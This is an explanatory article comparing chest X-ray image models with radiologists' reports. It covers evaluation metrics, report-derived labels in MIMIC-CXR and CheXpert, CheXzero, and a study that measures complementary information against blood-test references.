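# Radiologists and AI on chest X-rays: whether image models add information beyond radiology reports, and reports beyond models

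## What it means for an image model and a report to add to each other

The chest X-ray is the most common diagnostic X-ray examination. A radiologist, a doctor trained to interpret medical images, studies it and writes a report for the doctor who ordered it. Researchers have also trained neural networks to read chest X-rays, and on some findings these image models match or beat specialists. For a doctor who already has the report, a model's output for the same X-ray is worth having only if it adds useful information. A related question is what the report adds to the model's output.

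### What a radiologist works from

*Chest X-ray* (2024), a patient guide from the Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology, explains that bone appears white, muscle and organs grey, and the air-filled lungs dark because denser tissue absorbs more X-rays. Doctors order the examination for a bad cough, breathlessness, chest pain or fever, and to monitor pneumonia, heart failure or fluid around the lungs. The image may not show small cancers, and it does not show blood clots in the lungs. It also flattens a three-dimensional chest onto a plane, so the heart or a rib can hide a nodule. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* lists this difficulty alongside the substantial disagreement among radiologists who read the same images.

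Radiologists rarely have only the image. The doctor who orders the X-ray sends an indication, a line or two on why it is needed, and the radiologist can often look up the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why this information matters. An X-ray shows an opacity, a patch whiter than it should be, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one, even though the two images could be identical.

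In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 95.8% of radiologists also said they compare a new image with old ones when they have them. *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection* (Işık and Eren, 2026) measured what a model loses without the old image. The researchers took pairs of X-rays from 14,043 patients in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and trained a network to separate patients whose finding had cleared up from patients who had it at neither time. With only the latest image, the network's AUC (explained below) was between 0.49 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With both images, it was between 0.69 and 0.87. "Cleared up" means that the radiologist had stopped reporting the finding, so some of the gain may come from predicting what radiologists choose to report.

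Studies disagree on how much the patient's history helps radiologists read X-rays. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* and concluded that clinical information makes readings more accurate. In one of those studies, eight readers read 109 X-rays of various kinds twice, and their mean AUC was 0.75 without the history and 0.84 with it. In another, five readers of 247 chest X-rays did no better with the history. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 test in which five experienced radiologists were 77% accurate on plain X-rays without the history and 80% accurate with it. Experts looking for tuberculosis in 75 children improved more, from 60.4% to 70.7%, in *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*. Perhaps history helps most when the X-ray is ambiguous.

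The clinical history can also mislead radiologists. In a 1993 study that Castillo and colleagues include, four readers marked significantly more abnormal features on equivocal but normal X-rays of children when the accompanying history suggested disease. A report therefore reflects both what the image shows and what the radiologist was told. If a report predicts an illness better than an image model does, part of that advantage may come from the indication.

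### What the report contains and what the model returns

Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a report opens with the patient's details and the relevant clinical information, including the indication. In the body, the radiologist describes the findings in anatomical terms, notes anything that limited the examination and compares the image with earlier ones. In the impression, which comes last, the radiologist gives a diagnosis if possible, lists the alternatives if not, and suggests further tests where they would help.

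Radiologists also write reports to answer a doctor's question. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) says that if the doctor wants to rule out a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung, the radiologist should write that there is no evidence of one. It also allows a normal report to be short, so reports leave out a great deal. Işık and Eren found that when a report did not mark a finding as present, the radiologist had never mentioned it in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the finding. An unmentioned finding is usually absent, but not always.

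An image model takes in much less than a radiologist. Işık and Eren shrink each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels, which discards fine detail, and a standard network of the kind they start from returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each finding. The model that Agarwal and colleagues used, trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection, also has no access to the patient's history or vital signs. But such a model returns a number for every finding on every image, including findings nobody asked about, and a probability of 0.35 can be more useful than a report that doesn't mention the finding.

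### How to keep score

To compare an image model with a report, a study needs something to treat as the truth, called the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines this as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and uses "gold standard" only for a method that makes no errors. For chest X-rays, the reference standard might be a blood test, an ultrasound of the heart, a later death or the opinion of a panel of radiologists.

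The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher number than a randomly chosen well patient, with a tie counting as half. Because only the order matters, dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

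That division would ruin calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% probability of illness turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for ovarian tumours that reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, although 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied.

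The Brier score is sensitive to both. Take the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well), square it, and average over patients. In that form, which Van Calster and colleagues use, lower is better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, subtract the squared gap from one, so that higher is better, and the scores below follow them:

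score = 1 − (probability − outcome)²

Under this rule, a predicted 80% chance of illness scores 0.96 if the patient is ill and 0.36 if the patient is well. The correct probability scores best on average, so nobody can expect to improve their score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

### Accuracy, information and decisions

People often confuse three questions about radiologists and models. The accuracy question is whether the radiologist or the model is right more often. The information question is whether adding the model's output to the report improves on the best possible prediction from the report alone, or whether adding the report to the output improves on the best possible prediction from the output alone. A source that improves the prediction in this way has complementary information. The decision question is whether a radiologist working with the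 model does better than both the radiologist alone and the model alone, which Guo and colleagues call complementary performance.

An invented example with 1,000 patients, 300 of them ill, shows how the first two can differ. The radiologist calls each patient positive or negative, and the model labels each "high" or "low".

| Report | Model | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | High | 200 | 160 | 80% |
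| Positive | Low | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Negative | High | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Negative | Low | 500 | 40 | 8% |

Someone with no information would give every patient a 30% chance of illness. Someone with only the report would give 67% to the 300 patients with positive reports and 14% to the 700 with negative ones. Someone with only the model's output would give 55% to the 400 patients with high outputs and 13% to the 600 with low ones. Someone with both would use the four shares in the table. For accuracy, a probability of at least 50% counts as a prediction of illness.

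| Available information | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.790 | 0.500 | 70% |
| Model | 0.832 | 0.738 | 74% |
| Report | 0.848 | 0.762 | 80% |
| Both | 0.865 | 0.833 | 82% |

The model performs worse than the radiologist on every measure, but it still adds information to the report. Using both sources instead of neither raises the Brier score by 0.0752. The report alone accounts for 0.0576 of that, and the model adds the remaining 0.0176, about 23% of the total. The model adds this by separating patients whom the report groups together. Among patients the radiologist cleared, 30% of those the model rated "high" are ill, compared with 8% of those it rated "low". Guo and colleagues base their measure, the agent-complementary information value, on this kind of gain.

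Suppose we replace the model with a fake that picks 120 of the 300 patients with a positive report at random, then returns "high" for those 120 and "low" for everyone else. On average, 80 of the 120 are ill, as are 220 of the other 880. The fake's accuracy is therefore (80 + 660) / 1,000, or 74%, the same as the real model's. But it is useless to anyone who has the report, because its output is just the report plus random noise. A model with a given accuracy can therefore add a lot to the report or nothing, and comparing average accuracy can't show which.

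The step from 80% to 82% accuracy looks small partly because of the 50% cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold for acting should depend on the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act. Suppose doctors deciding whether to order a follow-up scan would accept four needless scans for each ill patient they find, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. With the report alone, they scan 300 patients and find 200 of the ill. With both sources, they also scan the 200 patients whom the radiologist cleared but the model rated high, and they find 60 more ill patients but do 140 more needless scans. If each ill patient found adds one point and each needless scan subtracts a quarter of a point, the two sources together score 200. The report alone scores 175, and so does the model alone, although its accuracy is six points lower.

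### From information to better decisions

All the figures for "both" assume an ideal user who knows the table and applies it without error, so they are an upper limit for real radiologists. If the model's output added nothing to the report, even this ideal user would gain nothing from seeing it, and a real radiologist probably would not either. In that sense, complementary information is necessary for complementary performance. However, a radiologist might still improve when the model's output contains nothing that a perfect user could not already have extracted from the radiologist's judgement and the image. A second number might correct the radiologist's badly calibrated probabilities, or a warning from the model might prompt another look at the image.

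Available information helps only if somebody uses it well, though. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which pairs of humans and AI systems did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also reanalysed an experiment on deepfake videos with 5,524 online participants. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgements carried about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements carried only about 30%, less than half of what they could have had by copying the AI.

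Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from a model that was more accurate than 78% of them, but the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

### When radiologists define the truth

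The arithmetic above depends on knowing which 300 patients are ill, but for most chest conditions nobody knows this. Agarwal and colleagues note that most of these conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what the radiologist recommended. So they had five experienced chest radiologists assess each case and used the average opinion as the reference standard. This is a sensible way to limit the effect of one radiologist's mistakes, but it cannot account for a sign of disease that radiologists as a group cannot detect.

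A dental example shows how much the choice of reference standard can affect a model's measured accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image, or the reviewers could not establish its source. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus of people reading the same images, but 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional CT scans. The product and the human readers probably missed many of the same lesions, which inflated the first figure.

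For a model that detects more than the readers do, the error is in the opposite direction and makes the model look worse. If the report is treated as the truth for the same 1,000 patients, the model's measured accuracy falls from 74% to 70%, and the measured value of adding it to the report falls to zero, because the report predicts itself perfectly. Scoring this way counts all 300 patients on whom the model and the report disagree as the model's mistakes, including 120 the model got right. Of those 120, 60 were ill and the radiologist had cleared them, and 60 were well and the radiologist had called them ill.

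## How MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert turn reports into training labels

An image model needs many thousands of labelled X-rays, and paying radiologists to label them would be expensive. Hospitals already hold a radiologist's report on almost every X-ray they take, so researchers use software to convert the reports into labels and train image models on these labels. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are two of the main public collections that supply them.

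### The two collections

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Stanford Hospital, California |
| Years | 2011–2016 | 2002–2017 |
| Images | 377,110 | 224,316 |
| Patients | 65,379 | 65,240 |
| Reports | 227,835 | 187,711 |
| Reports public since | 2019 | 2024 |

*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of patients who had a chest X-ray in the Boston hospital's emergency department. It includes every other chest X-ray those patients had at the hospital in the same years, including those from intensive care. Each report covers all the images from one examination, usually a front and a side view. The radiologists who wrote the reports had the earlier images, the reason for the examination and a short note on the patient's condition. Researchers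 can download the images and reports for free after taking a course on research with human subjects and signing an agreement not to share the data or try to identify patients.

MIMIC-CXR is especially useful for comparing models with reports because it links to the same hospital's medical records. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) released blood tests, diagnoses and dates of death for patients seen in the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019. An identifier called subject_id connects each X-ray to a patient in these records (MIMIC's *record list*). *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) counts 61,856 patients who appear in both MIMIC-CXR and the emergency part of MIMIC-IV. The curators replaced the dates with false ones but preserved the intervals between a patient's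 events, so a researcher can still find the blood test closest in time to an X-ray.

Researchers can use these records as a reference standard that no radiologist wrote, but the records have gaps. Blood test results exist only if a doctor ordered the test, and MIMIC-IV records deaths only up to a year after the patient's last discharge. Its data on deaths outside the hospital come from the Massachusetts state registry, so some deaths in other states are probably missing.

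*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released Stanford's images with labels but without the reports. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) published the reports in May 2024, along with details such as age, sex, insurance and whether the patient has died. For the five years in between, outside researchers could compare a model with CheXpert's labels but not with the radiologists' reports.

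### From a report to 14 labels

Irvin and colleagues wrote the CheXpert labeler, a program that applies fixed rules to a report's text. It fills in 14 labels, of which 12 are abnormalities:

- in the lungs: lung opacity, lung lesion, edema (excess fluid), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus), pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue)
- around the lungs: pneumothorax, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and "pleural other"
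- elsewhere: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest) and fracture

The other two are "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding".

Here is an invented report:

> **Findings:** The heart is moderately enlarged. Old fracture of the left sixth rib.
>
> **Impression:** Moderate left pleural effusion, larger than yesterday. No right pleural effusion. Left basal opacity could be due to atelectasis. Cannot exclude pneumonia. Heart size is stable. No pneumothorax.

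The labeler first searches the impression for phrases from a list compiled by radiologists, including synonyms and abbreviations. It finds seven mentions here, including two of pleural effusion. It doesn't search the findings section. For MIMIC-CXR, the curators used the findings only when a report had no impression.

Next, the labeler classifies each mention by the words around it. It checks for some expressions of uncertainty, then for negation, then for other expressions of uncertainty, and counts a mention as positive if no rule applies. The order matters for "cannot exclude pneumonia", because a negation rule that matches "exclude" would otherwise mark pneumonia as absent.

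Finally, the labeler combines the mentions of each finding. A positive mention overrides an uncertain one, and an uncertain mention overrides a negative one (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*). The mention of fluid on the left therefore overrides the mention of no fluid on the right.

| Label | Result | Deciding phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Positive | "Moderate left pleural effusion" |
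| Lung opacity | Positive | "Left basal opacity" |
| Atelectasis | Uncertain | "could be due to" |
| Pneumonia | Uncertain | "Cannot exclude" |
| Cardiomegaly | Uncertain | "Heart size is stable" |
| Pneumothorax | Negative | "No pneumothorax" |
| The other eight | Blank | None |

The labeler is good at finding mentions but weaker at recognising uncertainty. Irvin and colleagues compared its output with two radiologists' labels for 1,000 Stanford reports, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The average F1 was 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports results on 687 Boston reports, with an F1 of 0.96 for mentions of pneumonia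 but only 0.47 for recognising that a radiologist was unsure about it. Perhaps the Boston radiologists express doubt in ways that the Stanford rules don't cover.

### Information the labels lose

A report of a tiny right effusion, much smaller than last week, would get the same "positive" label as the moderate and growing left effusion above. The label omits severity, location and change over time. The old rib fracture is missing from the labels because it appears only in the findings, and the enlarged heart is labeled "uncertain" because the impression describes its size only as stable.

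Blanks are a bigger problem because they are so common. Chambon and colleagues found that radiologists didn't mention whether the heart was enlarged for 79% of CheXpert images, and explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart for only 5%. Researchers usually treat a blank as a negative. But Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, point out that intensive care patients have many X-rays in a row, and that radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart on them unless something important has changed. As a result, an X-ray that shows an enlarged heart can be labeled negative.

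The "uncertain" label also covers phrases that mean different things. Irvin and colleagues noticed that radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain. A panel that reviewed such images often found atelectasis but not consolidation. Treating uncertain atelectasis as positive during training gave an AUC of 0.858 for that finding, compared with 0.811 for treating it as negative.

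*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* describes newer label sets for MIMIC-CXR with 26 and then 40 categories. These can cover more kinds of finding, but a yes-or-no category still doesn't record how large an effusion is. So if a study treats report labels as the radiologist's decision and finds that a model adds information, some of that information may already be in the report's text.

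### Eight radiologists and 500 examinations

For testing, Irvin and colleagues wanted labels that didn't come from reports. Eight radiologists independently examined the images from 500 patients, without the patients' history or earlier X-rays. For each finding, they chose between present, probably present, probably absent and absent, and the researchers counted the first two as positive. The researchers used the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference standard and compared the models with the other three.

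The five radiologists on the panel often disagreed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, sorted the cases by how the panel voted. When the panel was unanimous, the three comparison radiologists matched its verdict about 95% of the time. When it split three to two, they matched it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A rate near 60% is expected for these cases, because if three in five radiologists would call an X-ray positive, a sixth has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority.

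Cases like these can make a weak model look as good as a specialist. For cardiomegaly, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 had an overall F1 of 0.66, close to the radiologists' 0.68, but on the unanimous cases its F1 was 0.35 lower than theirs. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement.

That is sensible for detecting weak models, but it doesn't help identify a model that is better than the panel. If a model can detect signs that radiologists find ambiguous, its advantage should show up mostly in cases where the panel disagrees, and the vote is least reliable in those cases.

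### Disagreement between reports and images

Jain and colleagues used the same 500 examinations to compare reports with images. One radiologist labelled the impressions without seeing the X-rays, and the researchers compared these labels with the panel's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across eight common labels, the average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain labels. Kappa was highest for support devices, at 0.74.

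The disagreements had a pattern:

| Finding | Positive on image only | Positive in report only |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 101 | 15 |
| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 |
| Edema | 26 | 49 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 65 |
| Fracture | 3 | 21 |

Reports omitted many enlarged hearts that the panel saw and mentioned many effusions that it did not see. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference in effusions partly to earlier X-rays, which only the reporting radiologist had. A radiologist who saw a large effusion last week may write "trace residual effusion" today, while someone with only today's image sees too little fluid to identify an effusion. In such a case, the report may well be correct despite the panel's disagreement.

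Some of the disagreement comes from labelling rules rather than medical judgment. Those labelling the reports were told to mark only the most specific finding, so if a report described an enlarged heart, they left the broader category, "enlarged cardiomediastinum", blank. The panel marked both. This difference probably explains most of the 223 cases in which only the panel marked the broader category, and it lowers the average kappa.

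Chambon and colleagues found a similar gap with the labeler itself. Its F1 was 0.92 against radiologists who had read the reports and 0.35 against radiologists who had looked at the images. The second figure is a strict measure because it weights rare and common findings equally and counts every uncertain label as positive. Still, the contrast suggests that most of the error comes from differences between the reports and what radiologists see in the images, which a better report labeler can't correct.

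Radiologists also disagree with some of the labels that language models produce from reports. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract findings from reports and a smaller model to sort them into 12 categories. Seventeen chest radiologists then checked the labels against the images, three for each of 1,000 examinations. In 619 examinations, at least two of the three did not fully accept the labels. That figure overstates the error rate because "agree mostly" counted as disagreement, one doubtful label was enough to reject an examination's whole set, and the researchers deliberately chose many examinations with several findings.

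Jain and colleagues tried to predict the panel's labels from the report instead. They trained an image model on CheXpert and ran it on the MIMIC-CXR images, then trained a language model, VisualCheXbert, to predict the image model's outputs from the impression alone. After they adjusted VisualCheXbert's outputs to fit the panel's labels, its average F1 on the 500 examinations was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeler.

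Much of that gain seems to come from learning the panel's conventions. A simple statistical adjustment of the CheXpert labeler's output reached 0.65. VisualCheXbert improved most on enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the instructions had differed, and did not improve significantly on edema or pleural effusion. But the adjustment works partly because reports contain clues to findings they don't name. When a radiologist labeled a report positive for pleural effusion, the odds that the panel saw a lung opacity were 4.4 times as high. Someone who knows how radiologists write can therefore learn more from a report than from its labels.

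### How a model can beat the reports it learned from

Irvin and colleagues trained their model on these noisy labels, then scored both the model and the labels from the original reports against the panel on five findings. On every finding except atelectasis, the report labels did no better than the model, even when the researchers resolved every uncertain label in the report's favour.

Averaging probably explains this. If a network can't tell a group of X-rays apart, it minimises its training error by outputting the share of them labelled positive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that radiologists report an obvious effusion 80% of the time and wrongly report one on 5% of clear X-rays. The model learns to output about 0.80 for X-rays with an obvious effusion and 0.05 for clear ones. With a cut-off of 0.50, it classifies both correctly every time, while a single report misses one obvious effusion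 in five.

This works only when the mistakes are scattered at random among similar images. Two further kinds of image show what happens when radiologists share an error:

| Appearance | Effusion? | Reports that mention one | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious effusion | Yes | 80% | 0.80 |
| Clear X-ray | No | 5% | 0.05 |
| Faint effusion | Yes | 20% | 0.20 |
| Scar that resembles an effusion | No | 60% | 0.60 |

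The model learns the average of the reports' labels, so at a cut-off of 0.50 it misses every faint effusion, although one report in five records it. A cut-off of 0.15 would recover these cases, because the model still ranks them above clear X-rays. But no cut-off can correct the error with the scars, since the model ranks them above the faint effusions. More reports of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates more precise. To correct them, researchers need labels from another source, such as CT scans or blood tests.

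Findings that radiologists habitually leave out of reports can have the same effect. If they rarely mention an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in intensive care patients, a network could learn to assign cardiomegaly a low probability when an image shows the tubes and wires typical of those patients.

The comparison with the panel may also make the model look better than it is. Both the model and the panel had only the current images, so the report was marked wrong whenever it correctly mentioned something that was clear only from an earlier X-ray. Irvin and colleagues also used 200 examinations labelled by three radiologists to choose the model's final version, so the model did not learn from reports alone. Averaging probably explains much of the model's success, but this test can't show how much.

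### CheXzero and learning from the text itself

CheXzero learns directly from the text of radiology reports, without a labeler. In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) trained two networks together on MIMIC-CXR. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Each training step uses 64 images and their reports, and adjusts the networks so that each image's numbers become more similar to those of its own report and less similar to those of the other 63.

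Matching "moderate left effusion" with the correct image is easier if the networks encode size and side, which the 14 labels discard. But if two patients in a batch both have normal X-rays, the training pushes each image away from the other patient's report, even though that report also describes it accurately.

After training, the researchers test for a finding by comparing the image with two short texts, such as "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis". If the similarity scores are *a* and *b*, the probability of atelectasis is

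probability = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A user can therefore ask about any finding that can be put into words, including ones for which nobody has made a label.

On the CheXpert test set, CheXzero's average AUC for five findings was 0.889. A standard network trained on labels reached 0.902, and the best label-trained network reached 0.931, so learning from text did not make the model more accurate on these findings. CheXzero's average F1 was 0.606, compared with 0.619 for three radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its advantage is the range of findings it can detect without training on labels for them. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it had an AUC of at least 0.70 for 38 of 57 such findings.

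CheXzero still depends on radiologists' labels and reports. Tiu and colleagues used CheXpert's 200 radiologist-labelled examinations to choose the best versions of the model and set its cut-offs. They trained its main version only on impressions, which leave out anything radiologists wrote only in the findings. They trained another version on full reports, mainly to test whether it could tell a patient's sex from the image, which it did with an AUC of 0.936. Even a full report omits whatever the radiologist overlooked or thought too minor to mention. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't be expected to detect a condition accurately if reports never mention it.

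## Five image models and the MIMIC-CXR reports, judged by blood tests

An image model trained on reports can inherit whatever radiologists systematically miss or leave out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, avoided this by training five image models on blood test results. They estimated how much each model's output adds to the labels from the radiologists' reports, and vice versa.

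Guo and three colleagues, all then at Northwestern University in Illinois, first posted the paper in February 2025. They published a later version, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Putting a number on information

The method starts from a decision problem, which consists of a state the decision-maker doesn't know, a set of possible decisions, and a payoff for each combination of decision and state. In Guo and colleagues' introductory example, the state is whether it will rain and the decision is whether to take an umbrella. The decision-maker loses 50 points for taking one on a dry day, 100 for getting caught in the rain without one, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of rain is *p*, taking the umbrella loses 50 × (1 − *p*) points on average and leaving it loses 100 × *p*, so taking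 it is better whenever *p* is above one third.

In the X-ray study, the state is whether the patient has cardiac dysfunction, the decision is a probability of dysfunction, and the payoff is the Brier score.

A signal is anything the decision-maker can observe before deciding, such as a model's output. The best attainable payoff, R(V), is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the signal V, knows how often each value of V occurs with each state, and always makes the best decision given that knowledge.

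The agent-complementary information value (ACIV) compares two of these payoffs. If D stands for the decisions an agent has already made, the value of adding V is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

Setting D to the radiologists' decisions and V to the model's output gives what the model adds to the radiologists. Swapping the two gives what the radiologists add to the model.

R(D) can be much higher than the payoff the agent actually earned. A radiologist who called every ill patient well and every well patient ill would have an accuracy of zero, but an ideal user could reverse the calls and score perfectly. ACIV therefore measures only whether the decisions reveal the information, not how well the agent used it. Guo and colleagues reason that an agent's decisions will vary with any information the agent uses. But if a radiologist notices something that doesn't change the decision, the method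 counts it as information the radiologist lacks.

ACIV is never negative, because an ideal user can ignore a useless signal. A value of zero can mean that the signal is unrelated to the state, or that the agent's decisions already reflect all the information in the signal. A signal that is useless alone can still be valuable in combination with another. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the state is whether two coin flips differ. Knowing one flip doesn't help predict the state, but knowing both determines it.

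With the Brier score, ACIV equals the average squared change in the ideal user's probability when the new signal arrives. Among the 1,000 invented patients, a "high" output from the model raises that probability from 67% to 80% for a patient with a positive report, and from 14% to 30% for one with a negative report. A "low" output lowers it from 67% to 40% after a positive report, and from 14% to 8% after a negative one. The average squared change is 0.0176, equivalent to a typical change of 13 percentage points.

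### Estimating it from data

The true frequencies in a real hospital are unknown, so Guo and colleagues estimate them. They fit one predictor of the state from D alone and another from D and V, choose the best decision for each predicted probability, and subtract the first predictor's average payoff from the second's. For the 1,000 patients, the first predictor would give one share for each kind of report, and the second would give the four shares in the table. The difference in average payoff would be the same 0.0176.

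This works best when the signals are simple. The number of cases needed to count the frequencies directly grows exponentially with the number of parts in a signal. Even 14 labels with three possible values each allow almost 4.8 million combinations, about 13 times the number of images in MIMIC-CXR, and the text of a report varies far more. Guo and colleagues therefore ran the reports through the CheXpert labeler and used the labels as the radiologists' decisions.

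They coded each label as positive, negative or uncertain. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the findings that the labeler left blank.

### Blood tests as the reference standard

Guo and colleagues linked the X-rays and reports in MIMIC-CXR to the hospital records in MIMIC-IV and used two blood tests, NT-proBNP and troponin, to decide who had cardiac dysfunction. NT-proBNP is a fragment of a hormone the heart releases when its walls stretch, as they do in heart failure. Troponin is a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle, and doctors use it mainly to diagnose heart attacks.

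NT-proBNP rises with age even in healthy people, so doctors use higher cutoffs for older patients. Common cutoffs for diagnosing acute heart failure are 450 picograms per millilitre below age 50, 900 from 50 to 75, and 1,800 above 75. Guo and colleagues took age-specific cutoffs from European guidance on NT-proBNP and an American heart failure guideline. They don't list the values, and they don't say whether one raised result was enough or how close in time the test had to be to the X-ray.

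The blood tests don't depend on the report, which is a major advantage in a reference standard because researchers can use them to find cases where the report, the model, or both are wrong.

Blood tests are also imperfect measures of heart disease. Kidney failure can raise both NT-proBNP and troponin, and obesity tends to lower NT-proBNP. A chest X-ray can show a dialysis catheter or a large body, so a model could learn to predict the test result partly from signs that have little to do with the heart. Those signs would count as information about the label, but they would not help a doctor assess the heart.

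Guo and colleagues fine-tuned five networks that had already been trained on other images. DenseNet, ResNet and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, which build up larger patterns from small neighbouring areas of an image. The Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The researchers used 12,228 images for training, 6,115 for validation and 12,229 for testing. On the test images, the AUC was 0.76 for Inception v3, 0.77 for DenseNet and ResNet, 0.78 for the Swin Transformer and 0.80 for the Vision Transformer.

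The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers kept all of a patient's images in the same set. MIMIC-CXR has almost six images per patient on average, so if the images were split at random, many patients would appear in both training and testing. A network could then score well partly by recognising patients whose blood test results it had already learned.

### What each source adds to the other

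All five models added information to the report labels. Guo and colleagues estimated that each model added at least 20% of the total available information value, which is how much better an ideal user does with the report labels and all five models' outputs than with no information. The report labels also added information to each model's output.

The paper doesn't express the 20% as a change in the Brier score, but in a separate check on the same task, the researchers estimated the total value of the available information at 0.076 to 0.108. If the same totals apply here, 20% is a gain of roughly 0.015 to 0.022, close to the 0.0176 in the invented example. With a gain of that size, seeing the model's output would typically change an ideal user's probability by 12 to 15 percentage points. That is enough to change what a doctor does for many patients near a decision threshold, but not for patients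 whose diagnosis is already clear.

The percentage also depends on what counts as "available". In the invented example, the model adds 23% of the information in the report and the model combined, or 8% of the information that perfect knowledge of who is ill would provide. The X-ray study's total of available information leaves out symptoms, past illnesses, electrocardiograms and everything else a doctor might consult. Including these would raise the total, and some would probably duplicate what the models detect.

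The five contributions also cannot be added together. All five networks trained on the same images and the same blood tests, so they probably learned many of the same signs. A hospital that already used one of them might gain little from a second.

These are gains for an ideal user, and people usually capture only part of them. Guo and colleagues compared ACIV with people's actual improvement in four tasks outside medicine, in which people made a judgement and then received an AI's confidence:

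| Task | ACIV of the AI over people's judgements | Actual fall in people's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

In every task, the actual improvement was less than 40% of the ACIV. The two tasks with the highest ACIV also had the largest improvements, but people improved more on the cities task than on the census task, which had a higher ACIV. In another experiment, 421 lay people estimated house prices with help from one of two models. The model with the higher ACIV did not reduce their errors significantly more overall (p = 0.555).

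### Choosing a model without choosing a threshold

The Brier score averages over every threshold at which a doctor might act, and gives them all equal weight. A particular hospital may care about only a few of them. For the invented patients, the value of the model changes a great deal with the threshold. As before, each ill patient whom a follow-up scan finds is worth one point, and the threshold determines the penalty for a needless scan:

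| Threshold for scanning | Penalty per needless scan | Scans with report alone | Scans with both | Points gained from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 300 | 500 | 25 |
| 35% | 0.54 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 300 | 200 | 20 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0 | 200 | 67 |

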